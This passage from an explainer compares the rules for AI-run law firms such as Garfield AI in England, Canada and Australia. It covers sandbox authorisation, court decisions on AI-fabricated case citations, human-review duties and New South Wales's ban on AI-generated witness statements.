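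The two firms also charge differently. Painworth takes 28% of what the client recovers, compared with the 33% or more that Zouhri says traditional firms charge. On a C$50,000 settlement, that would save the client at least C$2,500. For Taquidir, 28% of her £7,000 would have been £1,960, nearly five times what she paid Garfield. But she owed Garfield its fees whether she won or lost, while a client on a percentage fee normally owes the firm nothing for its work if the claim fails.

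Gideon Christian, who teaches AI and law at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian Press that DAVID is more of a legal assistant than a lawyer, but still "a huge game changer". Lee thought injury claims were a reasonable place to start because few go to trial and past cases show roughly what each is worth. She worried about privacy, and about chatbots that make clients feel understood by agreeing with them. Long has the same worry about language models in debt claims.

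Thomas reported in April that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising AI-enabled firms. That is true of full authorisation, but Alberta had by then let an AI service, Painworth, take on clients under supervision for about four months. A Canadian service like Garfield would struggle to follow Painworth, because by July 2026 the Law Society of Alberta had paused new applications to its sandbox. The Law Society also says the sandbox cannot authorise anyone to appear in court who could not already do so, so someone in Taquidir's position would still have needed a lawyer or another permitted representative to speak for her.

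### Zhang v Chen and the cases that followed

Canadian courts have addressed AI more than Canadian regulators have, mostly because of invented cases cited in court. The first known example was *Zhang v Chen*, decided by the British Columbia Supreme Court in early 2024. A lawyer had submitted two citations that ChatGPT had made up. Justice Masuhara wrote that generative AI was "still no substitute for the professional expertise" the justice system requires of lawyers, as quoted in the University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* (2025).

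According to Mach's *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* (2026), the court refused to order special costs, the heaviest penalty, against the lawyer because she had corrected the errors, apologised and not meant to deceive anyone. It did make her personally liable for other costs.

Mach reported that Canadian courts and tribunals had issued at least 150 more such decisions by late May 2026. Her figure comes from a tracker kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, and is probably the source of the "over 150" in Owens's article. In *Inconsistent consequences*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) counted 177 decisions up to June and recorded what happened in each.

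| | Decisions | Share with a serious sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | 74 | 37.8% |
| Tribunals | 103 | 6.8% |
| People representing themselves | 84.7% of the total | 15.3% |
| Represented parties | 15.3% of the total | 44.4% |

Serious sanctions here include costs orders, contempt proceedings and referrals to a regulator. In 60 of the 177 decisions, the judge or tribunal noticed the fake cases but took no action. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, thinks this is sometimes sensible, because a busy tribunal can ignore the fake cases and decide on the remaining arguments. But he argues that litigants should be able to predict the consequences, and at present one lawyer may have to pay C$17,550 personally while another order is for C$100.

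Owens presents the rulings as evidence that accuracy is the more immediate problem for Canada, but they support the case for a firm like Garfield more than he suggests. Of the 177 decisions, about 150 involved people without lawyers, who are the people such a firm would serve. Citations to nonexistent cases were at issue in 151, and Garfield's ban on proposing case law should prevent that mistake.

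The ban would do less about other kinds of AI misuse. Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, describes 28 decisions involving such misuse, including an invented quotation from a real case. Anyone who looked up the citation would have found it correct. Zouhri told Global News that DAVID has "no ability to hallucinate" case law because it draws on structured databases, but a database of real cases doesn't stop a model from misquoting one. These counts also don't cover false facts in a witness statement.

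### Human review in Canada

Owens reports that the Law Society of Ontario requires a human to independently verify AI output. In the 2025 Ontario case *Ko v Li*, where a lawyer cited non-existent cases in writing and at the hearing, Justice Myers said lawyers have a duty to ensure that a human reviews material prepared by "non-human technology". Since January 2026, Legal Aid Ontario's *2026 update to Lawyer Self-Report* (2025) has required lawyers on its roster to confirm annually that they follow the law society's AI guidance.

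None of this establishes how thorough the review must be. Maya Medeiros, a partner at Norton Rose Fulbright, told Mach that the standard of verification is still an open question. Garfield faces the same uncertainty in England after *Mazur*. If Ontario expects a person to check every document, Young's plan to review only a sample would not be acceptable there.

The need for lawyers to review AI work also limits how much a firm can save. Owens describes a document review at the firm McCarthy Tétrault that took one hour with AI instead of six, but says the senior lawyers who approve such work are as scarce as before. That scarcity is a bigger problem for a firm whose letters start at £2 than for one that bills by the hour.

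In July 2026, British Columbia's lawyers voted on a resolution asking their law society to certify digital tools, including AI tools, that they could use without fear of accidentally breaching their duties. This would have moved some of the burden of judging the tools to the regulator. The lawyers rejected the resolution by 986 votes to 845, with more than 400 abstaining, according to Mach (2026) in *Annual LSBC meeting*, so for now each of them has to judge the tools alone.

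In a June speech, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) described a recent decision by the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides many small claims online. In *Blanes v Stellers Jay Academy*, someone without a lawyer relied on non-existent cases. The tribunal gave those arguments no weight and, in Sookman's summary, noted that litigants cannot rely on AI-generated evidence or materials. If this rule is really that broad, it would exclude witness statements like the four that Garfield drafted, but if it covers only invented cases, Garfield's papers would probably pass.

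### Could Garfield open in Australia?

Australasian Lawyer says no Australian state or territory regulator has moved to approve an AI-only practice, and that a human lawyer must hold the practising certificate behind any regulated legal service. Named solicitors are also responsible for Garfield's work, so England differs less from Australia than the article suggests.

Australia also has looser rules than most of Canada on who can own a law firm. Astris Law's *Could an AI Law Firm Launch in Australia?* (2026) points out that Australia allowed non-lawyer ownership years before England did, and says that nobody has yet asked an Australian regulator for a Garfield-style authorisation. Astris is a law firm that advises businesses on such applications, so it has an interest in telling founders that "the door is not locked".

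QLS Proctor, which has less commercial interest in the answer, reached a similar conclusion for Queensland. It said that a system like Garfield's would fit the state's rules "to an extent". The firm would need to be a properly constituted law practice and, where the rules require it, have a lawyer as director who supervised the work. Beyond that, the journal saw no theoretical limit on how much of the production work a firm could automate.

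In practice, the journal described Queensland as "not ready for robo-lawyers". Lawyers there owe duties of competence and independent judgement as well as duties to the court, and the journal doubted that a firm could meet them while supplying claims and responses that no human had checked. It allowed one exception, a "self-service limited retainer", in which the client does most of the work and the firm takes on only a defined part. Garfield's customers supply the facts and approve each document, but Garfield also sends the letters and files the claim, so it might do too much to qualify.

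In Australia, the Victorian Legal Services Board restricted a lawyer's practice after a court referred him to it for misusing AI, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. He could no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and had to work under supervision for two years, with quarterly reports to the board. The same restrictions would bar a founder in Young's position from running the firm.

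### The witness statements would be the problem

Several Australian courts issued guidance on AI around the time of Taquidir's hearing. Victoria's Supreme Court published its practice note on 14 May, the day of the hearing, and warned that lawyers who cite unverified AI output could face sanctions. The state's County Court followed in June, requiring AI-produced content to be current, accurate and applicable to the right jurisdiction. The Federal Circuit and Family Court also published a practice direction in early June.

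Taquidir's letter, claim and bundle would probably meet these standards if a lawyer had checked them. Queensland's Practice Direction 5 of 2025, which covers the accuracy of references in submissions, does not apply to letters before trial or to pleadings such as particulars of claim. But QLS Proctor says that a lawyer who signs or presents any document to the court accepts responsibility for it.

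New South Wales is much stricter about evidence. Its Supreme Court's practice note on generative AI, in force since February 2025, forbids using it to generate the content of affidavits and witness statements, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a witness says. The statement must also disclose that nobody used AI to generate its content. Garfield could not have drafted Taquidir's four statements under that rule, even if a solicitor had reviewed every line and each witness had agreed with it.

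The rule might not have applied to her, because a claim for about A$13,200 (Robbie's conversion of the £7,000) is far too small for a state supreme court. It would normally start in a lower court or tribunal, and whether a similar rule applied would depend on the directions there. But a firm that wanted customers across Australia would have to follow different rules in different courts, and it would need a version of its software that interviewed witnesses without writing their evidence.

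The table compares the three countries as they stood in late 2026.

| | England | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may own or run a firm | Non-lawyers may own one with a regulator's approval | Alberta allows only lawyers to own one, outside its sandbox | Non-lawyers may own one, but a lawyer must supervise the legal work |
| Who answers for errors | The firm and its named solicitors | The responsible lawyer; non-lawyers in Alberta's sandbox are also bound by contract | The lawyer who holds the practising certificate |
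| What courts require of AI-drafted papers | Lawyers must not mislead the court; a declaration for witness statements is only a proposal | Human review in Ontario; rules vary by court and province | Accurate, verified content in Victoria; no AI-generated witness evidence in the NSW Supreme Court |

The main obstacles to a firm like Garfield AI are the ownership rules in Canada and the evidence rules in Australia, at least in New South Wales. England has been more permissive than either country on small claims, but the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration for witness statements would bring England's rules for larger cases close to those in New South Wales.
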